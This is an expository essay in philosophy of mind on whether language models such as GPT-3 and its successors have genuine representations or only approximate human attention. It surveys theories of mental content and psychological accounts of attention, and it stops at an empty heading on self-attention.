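# Do AI systems represent the world, or only reproduce human patterns of attention?

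## The question and how it arose

Language models such as GPT-3 and its successors produce text on almost any subject, and philosophers disagree about what goes on inside them when they do. On one view, these systems have inner states that represent the world. A state might be about Paris, for example, and be right or wrong about it. The philosopher Carlos Montemayor argues instead that the systems have learned from human writing to produce what an attentive human would have, and that they attend to nothing themselves.

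The two views answer different questions, although they look like rivals. Whether an AI system represents anything, whether it attends to anything, and whether its words mean anything are separate questions, and someone can answer yes to one and no to another without contradiction.

### Aboutness

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. The term has no special connection to intending to act. Suppose a woman in a shop believes there is milk in her fridge. Her belief is about that fridge, even if it is miles away. If her son finished the milk at lunch, her belief is false but still about the fridge.

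Now suppose she is holding a shopping list with "milk" written on it. The word is about milk too, but only because she wrote it and people can read it. Philosophers therefore say that the list has *derived* intentionality, while the belief has *original* intentionality because nobody has to interpret it for it to be about something.

A sentence on a screen has meaning at least in the way a shopping list does, because people read it. It is harder to say whether anything inside the machine is about the world in the way a belief is. A *representation*, as the term is used here, is a state that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Its *accuracy conditions* are how the world would have to be for the state to be right.

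### What GPT-3 was

The company OpenAI built GPT-3, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described it. It is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It works in *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every position in a text it computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

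the probability of each candidate token given all the tokens before it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a model might put most of the probability on "be". To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

A network works with numbers, so it first converts each token into a *vector*, an ordered list of numbers. In GPT-3 the list has 12,288 entries. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence. The network's 96 layers then revise it one after another, using information from the earlier tokens, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" after "savings". Engineers call the step that moves information between tokens *attention*, and the name is one source of confusion in this debate. When people ask whether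 a language model has inner states that represent something, these vectors are the usual candidates.

A training procedure, not a programmer, set the 175 billion adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, that determine how the layers revise the vectors. The procedure ran the network on existing text, compared its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusted the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. A p of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and English-language Wikipedia.

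This procedure refers only to tokens, not to Paris or milk. Yet the trained network answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, with no search engine or sample questions, and 71.2% when the prompt included some worked examples. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout, and it picked up the form of the task from the prompt. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the network was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks it had seen in training, and they suspected that the answer varied from task to task. This technical question is related to the philosophers' dispute.

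### How current systems differ

Brown and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their method. The training objective weighted every token equally, regardless of which ones mattered most to predict. The network was trained without video or physical interaction. They also thought useful systems might be better described as taking actions toward goals than as making predictions. They suggested learning the objective from people, training with rewards (*reinforcement learning*) and adding images.

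OpenAI has since done all of this. Prediction of the next token is now only the first stage of training. Developers then train the network further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, as Millière and Buckner explain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. GPT-6 Astra also accepts images and, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, can fill in online forms, install and test software, and keep notes when a job outgrows the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens. The software directory TrustList, in *GPT-6.2 Astra*, lists 1,050,000 for the model of that name, which came out in November 2026, about five hundred times as many.

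The evaluation group METR roughly measures what AI systems can do by their *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a system is predicted to complete successfully half the time. GPT-3's time horizon was about nine seconds on METR's original version of the measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November 2026 update that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week. The tasks are mainly software work with checkable results, and the figure measures their difficulty, not how long the system runs alone. Results are more mixed on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six leading models on tasks from its own office, none met the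 standard it sets for employees.

A photograph, or an error message from a program an AI system has just run, gives the system information about the world that doesn't come from a person's description. Anyone who doubted that GPT-3 represented the world because it was trained only on text therefore has to reconsider that doubt for its successors, which can use images and tools. Images and tools do much less to answer someone who thinks a system must have needs of its own to represent the world.

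### The exchange of July 2020

The debate about GPT-3 began on the philosophy site Daily Nous in July 2020, when most of the site's readers had never heard of the system. *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues (2020), collected brief first thoughts from nine philosophers. Its editor, Annette Zimmermann, stated one side of the later dispute, that GPT-3 was trained on what people had said and written and reproduced just that, including their prejudices.

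David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, called GPT-3's training mindless because it only analysed the statistics of language. But he argued that doing this really well takes some capacities of general intelligence, and that GPT-3 showed glimmers of them. He was less sure that it understood anything, because it never connected its words to perception and action. It also didn't look much like an agent to him, because it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

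Amanda Askell, a philosopher then working at OpenAI, gave an example of GPT-3 taking on the views of whichever speaker the prompt introduces. It praises science when it continues as Sarah, who likes science, and criticises it when it continues as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Askell concluded that the system lacks a coherent identity or state of belief across contexts. This is evidence against a settled opinion about science somewhere in the network, but much weaker evidence against representation in general, since the network might still correctly represent who is supposed to be talking. Askell had also tried GPT-3 on a language she had made up, and it seemed to find the rule. She had begun to doubt that it is easy to tell whether a system is generalising or recombining things it has already seen.

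Montemayor started from the view that language satisfies what he called representational needs. These needs depend on the environment to be met, and only agents living in an environment have them and care whether they are met. Conversation also rests on *joint attention*, in which two or more agents attend to the same thing and are aware of doing so together. By *attention* he meant what psychologists mean, an agent's selection of what is relevant and suppression of what is not. An *attention routine* is an organised, often unconscious series of such selections made for a task, as when an experienced driver checks a mirror. GPT-3, he wrote, was still far from the selective attention routines that genuine communication requires.

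All three based their arguments on GPT-3's writing and on how OpenAI had made the model. None had looked inside the network, although Chalmers remarked that, for consciousness, much depends on what sort of processing goes on among its 175 billion parameters.

### Montemayor's question

Three years later, Montemayor (2023) stated the question more precisely in *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*. GPT-3 selects portions of text and sets them in context in a way that resembles attention. Montemayor considers it open to debate whether its states are genuine representations or "merely causal and functional approximations" of them. For him, a genuine representation is about only one feature of the environment, and it can misrepresent that feature while still being about it.

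An approximation of a representation would presumably be a state that has the right causes and effects but is about nothing. For example, GPT-3's vectors might contain a pattern that appears whenever the text concerns Paris and makes the output "France" more likely when someone asks for the country. In that conversation, the pattern plays the same role as a thought of Paris would. Is it about Paris? Many theories of representation hold that suitable causes, use and history make a state a representation. Someone who accepts such a theory would find it hard to say that a state could approximate a representation perfectly without being one.

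Montemayor argues that even if GPT-3's representations are genuine, there are solid reasons to deny that it pays attention, chiefly that it has no motivations arising from needs of its own. When you look at an apple, he says, you see the apple, not your retina or your visual cortex. Seeing it depends on both, but the apple is what you are looking for when you are hungry. He suggests that only agents seem to represent their surroundings in a way that satisfies their cognitive needs.

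If a system can have genuine representations and still fail to attend, as this concession allows, then the same system can represent the world and only match the results of human attention. So the question has four possible answers: a system may do both, only the first, only the second, or neither.

One view is that language models both represent and attend, as a driver watching for an exit does. Of the philosophers Millière and Buckner survey, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever come closest to this view. They argue that we are justified in saying that these systems answer questions, and that this justification extends to the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. Attending to the question would fit naturally with these, though attributing it is a further step. Montemayor allows that some future system might qualify, provided that its attention served its own needs and motivations.

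The reverse of Montemayor's concession, that a system attends but represents nothing, has no obvious defender. Someone could reach this position by defining attention as mere selection, so that anything that gives some inputs more weight than others attends. GPT-3 would then attend by definition, even if its vectors were about nothing. A spam filter would also attend, which is a good reason to want a richer definition. The position is hard to hold on Montemayor's own account, because he takes attention to guide an agent toward satisfying its representational needs.

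Others hold that language models do neither. Montemayor leans this way a page after his concession, where he writes that such systems "don't really have representations with systematic and stable contents". His case about attention does not require a claim this strong. Millière and Buckner attribute a related view to Lisa Titus, that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn what words mean, but extending their conclusion to the system's inner states would take another argument.

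The remaining answer, which Montemayor granted for the sake of argument, is that the systems represent but do not attend. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière could accept it without changing their view. They argue that training on human preferences can select inner states that contribute to factually accurate answers, and can thereby give those states the function of carrying information about the world. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein could also accept it, since they find strong evidence of representation in language models and leave open whether it amounts to belief. These authors differ from Montemayor's stronger claim mostly over the standard a state must meet to count as being about something. He requires contents that are systematic and stable, while Mollo and Millière look to the history that gave the state its function.

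## What accuracy conditions are and what it takes to have them

The accuracy condition of the woman's belief about her fridge is that there is milk in it. In general, C is the accuracy condition of a state when

the state is accurate if C holds, and inaccurate if C does not hold.

The definition does not require C to hold, so her belief kept the same accuracy condition when her son finished the milk. Philosophers often call a state's accuracy condition its *content*.

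Perceptual experiences seem to have accuracy conditions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* describes someone who looks into a mirror without realising it and seems to see a red fish in front of her, when the fish is behind her. Her experience would be accurate only if there were a red fish in front of her. Some philosophers disagree. Charles Travis argues that when you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner, your experience only presents the scene to you. You may then judge that they are lovers, and that judgement can be wrong. On his view, accuracy conditions belong to the judgement rather than the experience.

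Something can mislead people without having an accuracy condition. A car in the driveway may make you think, wrongly, that your neighbour is home, but nobody would call the car inaccurate.

### Truth, satisfaction and information

The truth conditions of a sentence such as "There is milk in the fridge" match the accuracy condition of the woman's belief, but the sentence, like the shopping list, depends on people for its meaning. Truth is also usually all or nothing, while accuracy can also be partial, as when a map gets a coastline right and the distances wrong.

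Desires have *satisfaction conditions*. If someone wants chocolate, her desire is satisfied when she gets some. If she gets none, her desire is unsatisfied, but it isn't inaccurate. It is still about chocolate, so a state can be about something without being the kind of state that is accurate or inaccurate. The dispute about representation concerns states that are more like beliefs.

Information is easier to confuse with representation. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so a stump with twelve rings carries the information that the tree lived for twelve years. In a terrible year a tree may add no ring. Someone who then counts eleven rings and concludes the tree was eleven years old is mistaken, but the stump hasn't misrepresented anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes the same point about measles. Colleen's spots mean measles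 only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" means that she has measles even when she is well.

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of this relation, which he called *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C when C in fact holds and, given suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1.

A state R indicates C only if C holds, so R cannot indicate C falsely. To make error possible, a theory of representation therefore has to add something to information.

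### Montemayor's test and the disjunction problem

Montemayor's definition of a genuine representation, in *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, requires the state to stay about its one feature even when it gets that feature wrong. If a red fish looks blue to you, your experience is wrong about the fish's colour because it is still about that colour. The more reasonable reading of "one feature" is that there must be a fact about what the state is about, which rules out the alternatives. Read literally, the limit would exclude any thought about two things at once.

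It is hard to explain how a physical state could pass this test. The simplest proposal is what Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory. Robert Cummins's *Covariance II* (1989) summarises it as the claim that a type of mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes the symbol to occur. Suppose a pattern of activity in a farmer's brain, H, occurs when she sees a horse, and one dark night a cow causes it. We want to say that H is about horses and that she has mistaken a cow for a horse. But cows on dark nights also reliably cause H, so the crude theory implies that H means "horse or cow on a dark night", which correctly describes the cow. The theory adds the cause of any apparent mistake to the symbol's content in the same way, so it leaves no room for mistakes.

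Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the unwanted content. It arises even when nobody makes a mistake. Asking the farmer what animal won the Derby may also cause H, but H isn't about questions. A second problem is to explain why H is about the horse and not another cause in the chain between the horse and the farmer's brain, such as the image on her retina. Philosophers call this the problem of *distal content*, because the horse is the distant cause. Montemayor's remark that you see an apple and not your retina raises the same problem.

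Appealing to an interpreter can't solve these problems. Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that the word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think about cats, but explaining thoughts the same way would lead to a regress. The theories that follow are all attempts to find something in nature that could fix content instead. They must explain both what makes a state a representation at all and what gives it its particular content, two questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates.

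### Causes and information

One early repair was to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. Horses cause H in good light and cows don't, so H is about horses. Fodor objected that this doesn't explain why H keeps its meaning in bad light, when it might instead mean "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night. Retinal images also cause H in normal conditions, so the problem of distal content remains.

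Dretske's first answer appealed to learning. During a training period, a teacher makes sure that only horses set off H. Training gives H the job of responding to horses, so a cow that sets it off later causes an error. Fodor objected that if the cow had turned up on the last night of training, it would have set off H then too, so the farmer could equally well have learned a state for "horse or cow on a dark night". The teacher meant her to learn "horse", but a theory that relies on what the teacher meant assumes what it was supposed to explain. It is also hard to say when learning ends.

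Dretske later proposed, more generally, that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things don't always perform their functions, which leaves room for error. He tried the idea on an ocean bacterium that cannot survive in oxygen-rich water. It contains tiny magnets that pull it toward magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upward to its death. This looks like a natural error that doesn't depend on a human interpreter.

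This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because the bar magnet really did change that field. The magnets' history fits both descriptions, since selection favoured them for indicating the sediment by indicating the field. Dretske concluded that only a creature able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing could have a state definitely about that thing. This would deny definite content to innate perceptual systems, which seems a serious drawback, and he later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

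Fodor's own theory did without functions. His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses, and correct uses don't depend on mistakes. H means "horse" if

1. it is a law that horses cause H;
2. anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, while horses would cause H even if the other things did not; and
3. this dependence holds at a given time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

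Fodor called the relation *asymmetric dependence*. Cows on dark nights cause H only because they look like horses and horses cause H. If horses stopped causing H, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause H if cows stopped. So H means "horse", and it is an error when a cow causes it. Fodor added the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food already did, but salivating doesn't mean food.

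The best-known test case for all these theories is the frog. A frog catches flies by shooting out its tongue at small, dark things that move past, and it will also snap at a pellet that someone flicks past it. A state in its visual system, F, sets off the snap. If F is about flies or food, the pellet has caused an error, but if F is about small, dark, moving things, F was accurate.

The crude causal theory includes the pellets in the content of F. Dretske's formula allows either answer, for the same reason as with the bacterium. Fodor's dependence test seems to favour small, dark, moving things, because flies set off F only because they are small, dark and moving. If flies became large and pale, pellets would still set off F.

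The same reasoning also suggests an unwanted conclusion, that F is about the retina. Small, dark, moving things set off F only because they produce a certain pattern on the frog's retina, and that pattern would set off F even if something else produced it. With several senses and many possible patterns, there may be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case F would have no content. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa add that an electrode could produce most brain states directly, whether or not horses did, so Fodor's second condition would rarely hold. Critics have also asked why cows' causing H should depend on horses' causing it unless H already means "horse".

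### Functions

The idea that functions explain error is much more promising with an independent account of functions, and biology offers one. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands did so and selection favoured them for it. On this *etiological* account, a function depends on history. *Teleosemantic* theories derive the possibility of misrepresentation from the possibility of malfunction or failure. Most of their defenders hold that learning and other kinds of selection can also create functions.

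In Ruth Millikan's theory, a producer makes a representation and a consumer responds to it. For example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. When diving helped beavers survive in the past, and so helped preserve the habit, it did so because there was danger. Millikan concludes that the slap means danger. More generally, she holds that a representation's content is the condition that must hold for its consumer to do its job in the way that earlier consumers did when selection favoured them.

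False alarms can be very common on this theory, as long as the slap coincided with danger often enough for diving to be worthwhile. This is an advantage over Dretske's definition of indication, which required a probability of 1. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives a similar analysis of monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when that response would help the monkey survive, that is, when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively. A related view, success semantics, which began with the philosopher Frank Ramsey, defines the truth of a belief by the success of actions based on it.

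On Millikan's account, the frog's F represents food. The mechanism that fires the tongue has the function of feeding the frog, and it did this in the past when F coincided with something edible. The pellet therefore makes F false. The account also solves the problem of distal content, because F can't represent light or retinal images if they never fed the frog. By the same method, the bacterium's state represents oxygen-free sediment, and the bar magnet causes it to misrepresent.

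Karen Neander argues instead that a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that frogs had, and a frog's visual system cannot detect whether something is nutritious. So F represents something small, dark and moving, and the frog is right about the pellet. Frogs can still misrepresent on her account, as when one with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg. Neander adds that F represents the object rather than the pattern on the retina, because selection favoured responding to retinal patterns as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round.

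So two theories that both rely on the frog's evolutionary history disagree about whether the frog has made a mistake. Neander argues that her answer fits the science of vision, in which the brain represents an object's surface features before its deeper properties. Millikan's answer explains why catching flies benefited frogs. Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020) lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve this problem of *indeterminacy*, and describes it as a leading reason many suspect the whole project might fail.

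Paul Pietroski invented a case that makes Millikan's choice look odd. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable state that red things cause. Each morning the kimu with the mutation climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Selection favours the mutation only for this reason. On Neander's theory the state means "red". On Millikan's it means "no snorf here", even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and points out that an animal can represent a property its senses cannot detect, such as being nutritious.

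Both of them face a more general objection from Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment. By accident, particles in a swamp form an exact duplicate of Davidson. Nobody could tell the two apart, but the duplicate has no history of selection or learning. On a strictly historical theory, its states have no functions, so none of its apparent beliefs is true or false. Such a theory implies that two systems can be identical inside and behave identically while only one of them represents anything. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman can be wrong, as people in 1700 would have been wrong to think that there could be water that wasn't H₂O. Others, including Bence Nanay, prefer to define functions without history.

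Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a difficulty for Dretske and Fodor as well as Millikan. Perhaps nothing in the world has the colours we see. Our colour experiences would then all be consistently wrong in the same way. It is hard for theories that fix the content of an experience by what it tracks to allow this, because the experiences would never have tracked those colours.

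### Structures that a system uses

Maps suggest another way for a state to be about something. On a good map, the relations between the dots match the relations between the towns. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, defines a *structural correspondence* as a way of assigning inner items to outer ones so that the pattern of relations is preserved. If f assigns an outer item to each inner item, then for inner items a and b,

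a stands in relation R to b exactly when f(a) stands in relation S to f(b).

R and S can be different relations. In a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain, *place cells* become active when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighboring places tend to have strong connections to each other, so the strength of a connection corresponds to closeness in space.

Correspondences like this are too common to be enough for representation. The two, three, four and five of hearts, in order, correspond to any four towns from south to north, and also to any four people from youngest to oldest, but the cards don't represent the towns or the people. So defenders of structural theories require the system to *exploit* the correspondence. The system must use its inner structure to do a task, and its success must depend on how well that structure matches the things the task involves. A rat's brain meets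 this requirement in some models of how rats plan a route. In these models, the brain runs through its network of place cells while the rat isn't moving along the route, and finds the shortest way to a goal. If the network connects two places that have a wall between them, the rat will plan a route it cannot take.

This offers an answer to the disjunction problem. The structure represents the things whose arrangement explains the rat's success, whatever else sets the cells off, and it misrepresents them where the match fails. But the answer depends heavily on what counts as the task. A network that matches the layout of a maze probably also matches the layout of the smells in it, and only the task can determine which layout it represents. Artiga (2026) doubts that any interpretation of structural representation can serve the theoretical purposes recent authors have for it.

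Shea combines structure with information and function. On his account, a system that represents produces certain outcomes *robustly*, in response to different inputs and in different conditions. Selection, learning or the system's own survival must have stabilised these outcomes. The system's inner parts must also correlate with the environment, or correspond to it in structure, in a way the system can exploit. As Egan (2020) explains in *Content is Pragmatic*, the system must also process these parts by an algorithm that is crucial to its success. The content of a part is then the condition or structure that helps to explain how the system succeeds.

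In the frog's case, structure helps explain how the frog represents where something is, but not what it represents as being there. Suppose the frog has a family of F states, one for each direction, with neighbouring states for neighbouring directions. The tongue mechanism uses this arrangement to aim. If a prism in front of the frog's eye makes a fly on the left set off the state for the right, the tongue misses, and the frog has misrepresented where the fly is. But the arrangement is the same whether the thing in that direction is a fly or a pellet. To explain what the frog represents as being there, Shea would turn to correlation and function. Frogs fed themselves because F correlated with food, so his answer is probably close to Millikan's, on which the pellet causes an error.

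Critics such as Michael Rescorla think Shea's requirements are too weak. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't produce a robust outcome, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely does. History also matters to Shea, so Swampman would represent nothing at first. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea allows it to acquire representations once it has interacted with its surroundings and learned from success and failure.

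### Where original intentionality comes from

All these theories are meant to explain original intentionality, the kind that the woman's belief has and her shopping list lacks. John Searle and Daniel Dennett disagreed about whether it exists.

Searle held that there is, and that brains produce it much as stomachs produce digestion. He called it *intrinsic* intentionality. He distinguished it from the derived kind, which words have, and from cases where people merely talk as if something had intentionality, as when someone says her lawn is thirsty. Searle would probably have put the bacterium in this last group. He also came to think that a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious. His view fits the ordinary conviction that we know what we are thinking about without consulting our evolutionary history, but it doesn't explain what feature of the brain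 makes a state be about milk.

Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. One of his examples was a vending machine built to detect American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin happens to have the same effect on it. At first, the machine seems to make an error when it accepts the local coin. Once its new owners use it to sell drinks for that coin, accepting the coin is correct and accepting an American quarter is an error, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett argued that the same is true of human brains, with natural selection and learning in place of a designer and owner. He concluded that our intentionality is derived too, and that where our history doesn't settle what a state means, no other fact does.

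Searle could answer that selection has no thoughts, so it can't lend meaning as an interpreter does, and that Dennett is stretching the word "derived". This seems right about the word, but it doesn't help Searle much with the frog. Dennett can explain why philosophers cannot agree about the frog by saying that there may be no exact answer. It is harder to say whether the same is true of human beliefs. If it is, there might be no fact about whether the woman's belief is about milk or about anything that looks and tastes like milk. Karl Bergman argues that it need not be true of human beliefs, and that the frog's state is indefinite only in the mild way that a vague word is. If he is right, Montemayor's demand for a single feature is reasonable for human beliefs but too strict for frogs.

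### William Ramsey's demand

Someone could accept one of these theories and still wonder whether calling a state a representation explains anything. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) argues that it often doesn't. He compares representations with the solid spheres of ancient astronomy. Ptolemy needed the spheres to keep the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus had the Earth turn instead, which made the spheres unnecessary, but he and others kept them. Ramsey thinks many newer theories of the mind have kept representations in the same way.

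Ramsey asks us to imagine a theory that explains some mental ability using only mechanisms, without representations. The mechanisms would presumably have inner states that respond to particular inputs and help to cause the behaviour. But many researchers would call any such state a representation. If we used the word that way, nobody could even describe a mind that lacked representations, and the claim that minds have them would be empty. Ramsey therefore thinks a state should count as a representation only if it does something that we can't explain without treating it as standing for something else. Tyler Burge makes a related complaint about teleosemantic theories, which he thinks attribute representations to plants and bacteria where doing so explains nothing.

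The bacterium does badly by this standard. Its magnets turn it, it swims the way it is facing, and the sediment lies in that direction. Adding that the magnets "represent" the sediment explains little more about how the bacterium gets there. Teleosemanticists reply that calling the arrangement a representation explains why it exists and what has gone wrong when a bar magnet sends the bacterium the wrong way. But a heart also has a function and can fail, and nobody thinks that it represents blood. The rat is a better case. If its brain uses a network of place cells to work out a route before it sets off, we cannot explain why the route succeeds without mentioning that the network matches the maze.

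## Human attention and the attention step in a transformer

Even a complete theory of representation would not settle whether a language model attends to anything. That depends on what attention is in people and on what happens in the step that engineers call attention. This is the central step of a *transformer*, the kind of network used in GPT-3 and most language models since.

### Attention in people

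In the 1950s Colin Cherry played a different voice into each ear of his participants and asked them to repeat what one of the voices said. They managed this, but people in such experiments could report little about the other voice beyond basic features such as its pitch. Donald Broadbent concluded that hearing has a bottleneck and that a filter blocks the ignored voice early on. Neville Moray then showed that people could notice their own name in the voice they were ignoring, which is hard to explain if the filter removes that voice before the brain recognises any words. Anne Treisman suggested that the filter only turns the ignored voice down. Others thought that the brain recognises the words in both voices and selects between them afterwards.

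Wayne Wu, a philosopher who works on attention, tells most of this history in his entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The experiments show the main features of attention. People select some things at the expense of others, and can select only a few at once. Their goals help control what they select, but a stimulus such as a name can also capture their attention.

The limits of human attention can be surprisingly tight. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes in a basketball game. Half of the viewers failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. In visual search, people seem to notice a green E among red Es at once, however many red ones there are. But when they have to find a red E among red Fs and green Es, neither colour nor shape alone is enough to identify it, and each extra letter adds to the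 time they need.

Michael Posner studied how goals control attention. His participants kept their eyes on a central point while an arrow indicated where a target would probably appear. Compared with an uninformative cue, they did better when the arrow was right and worse when it was wrong. They must therefore have shifted their attention without moving their eyes, which psychologists call *covert attention*.

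Besides what serves their goals or stands out, people attend to things that have brought them rewards in the past and things they fear. Much of this attention is automatic. The eyes jump to a new place one to three times a second, and people plan few of these jumps. Someone at a party may keep glancing over your shoulder without knowing it.

### Selection for action and priority

Like spam filters, the light receptors in the eye select some inputs over others, and nobody would say that they attend. Wu's proposal is that attention is selection that guides a subject's response. He describes a hungry donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay. It can see both but can walk to only one, and it will starve unless something favours one of them. An intention might do it, or a ray of sun that happens to fall on the left-hand bale. When the donkey selects that bale in order to walk to it, it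 attends to the bale. In general,

subject S attends to target T, in some mode such as sight or memory, in order to respond in way R.

In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, Wu argues that attention is already part of action. On this view, an agent attends whenever it acts if it has several possible inputs, several possible responses and biases that settle which input will guide which response.

In *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention*, Henry Taylor (2015) objects that this counts too much as attention. When he reaches for a can of soup in a shop, his belief that he has a can opener at home helps to guide him, but he isn't attending to the can opener "in any way at all". Wu could reply that the belief is one of the biases that explain why Taylor selects the can, not something he selects. This reply seems fair, but it requires a principled line between what biases a selection and what the subject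 selects.

The philosopher Sebastian Watzl thinks of attention as ranking, in which a person gives some of their many current mental states priority over others. In *Structures of the Mind*, he points out that you can switch from organising what you see around this text to organising it around the colour of your window. You may still be seeing the same things, but their order of priority has changed. Watzl calls this order a *priority structure*, and attention the activity of regulating it. Whatever stands out in the world or the body shapes this activity passively, while the person's desires, judgements and intentions shape it actively. He compares attending to swimming in a strong current, where you are doing something but may not end up where you want to be.

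Watzl also argues that attention makes behaviour flexible by bringing together what is happening in the world and what the animal currently wants. He rejects the common idea that it exists to protect a limited brain from too much information, because earthworms would then need it more than we do. He thinks that earthworms have no attention and therefore react in the same way to the same stimulus every time. A bumblebee, by contrast, distinguishes the colours of flowers more finely when it can expect a large reward of nectar, and less finely when a spider is lurking nearby.

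### Doubts about the concept

Taylor doubts that any definition will cover every case of attention and nothing else. An older version of Watzl's account defined attention by what is central and what is peripheral in consciousness, but Taylor objects that we can understand "central" here only if we already understand "attended to". Jesse Prinz identifies attention with availability to working memory, the store that holds information for immediate use. But for most readers, the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia has been available to working memory for years, and they weren't attending to it until now.

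Christopher Mole holds that attention is a way of doing a task, not a process in its own right. By his definition, you do a task attentively if none of the mental resources that could serve it are being used for something else. Taylor imagines a driver who uses a tenth of her resources on the road and leaves the rest idle. Mole's definition implies that she is driving attentively. If she used 95 per cent on the road and the rest on vague thoughts about dinner, she would be driving far better but, by Mole's definition, not attentively.

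Taylor concludes that the word "attention" is like the word "game". Games resemble one another in various ways without sharing a single essence, yet it can be literally true that someone is playing one. If he is right, we can't settle whether a machine attends by applying one definition. We would have to compare what the machine does with human attention, feature by feature, and decide whether the resemblance is close enough.

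Some psychologists go further and doubt that attention explains anything. Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, argue that selectivity is a by-product of how complex nervous systems evolved to control movement. They recommend that scientists stop using "attention" to name a particular brain system. Ruth Rosenholtz has proposed banning attention as a mechanism in theories of vision. Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, agrees that describing attention as a mechanism is often useless, because attention is what scientists are trying to explain. A brain mechanism may enable a person to attend without being her attention, just as petrol enables a car to run without being the car. On this view, it would be a mistake to look for attention in any single component of a brain or neural network.

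### Attention routines

People rarely attend to just one thing and stop, so Montemayor (2019) writes of attention routines in *Inferential Integrity and Attention*. On this account, a routine starts with an input, which triggers a guided process of selection to obtain an answer.

Eimer (2014) divides visual search into preparation, guidance, selection and identification. If you are looking for a friend in a crowded station, you prepare by keeping in mind what you are looking for, perhaps a tall woman in a red coat. This guides your search, because red things anywhere in view become more likely to attract your attention. You then select one of them and check whether it is her. If it is a man's red suitcase, you suppress it and go on to the next red thing.

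Guidance saves a lot of time. Wolfe and Horowitz (2017) estimate that people can attend to perhaps 20 to 50 items a second, so searching a scene with a thousand objects would take 20 to 50 seconds. If you can limit the search to red objects and only twenty are red, a second is enough. A loud bang can interrupt the search, but you will probably resume it afterwards because you still want to find your friend.

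Much of a routine like driving can be unconscious. An experienced driver may be aware of deciding to overtake a lorry, but not of deciding to look at the mirror, the lorry and the gap ahead. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor argues that these glances still belong to her, unlike her digestion, because they are part of her plan to reach her destination. She is also responsible for them. If she hits a cyclist because she didn't check the mirror, she can't excuse herself by saying that her glances are automatic.

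Montemayor requires an attending agent to have needs of its own but doesn't require it to be conscious, so a machine without consciousness could still attend in his sense.

### How self-attention works

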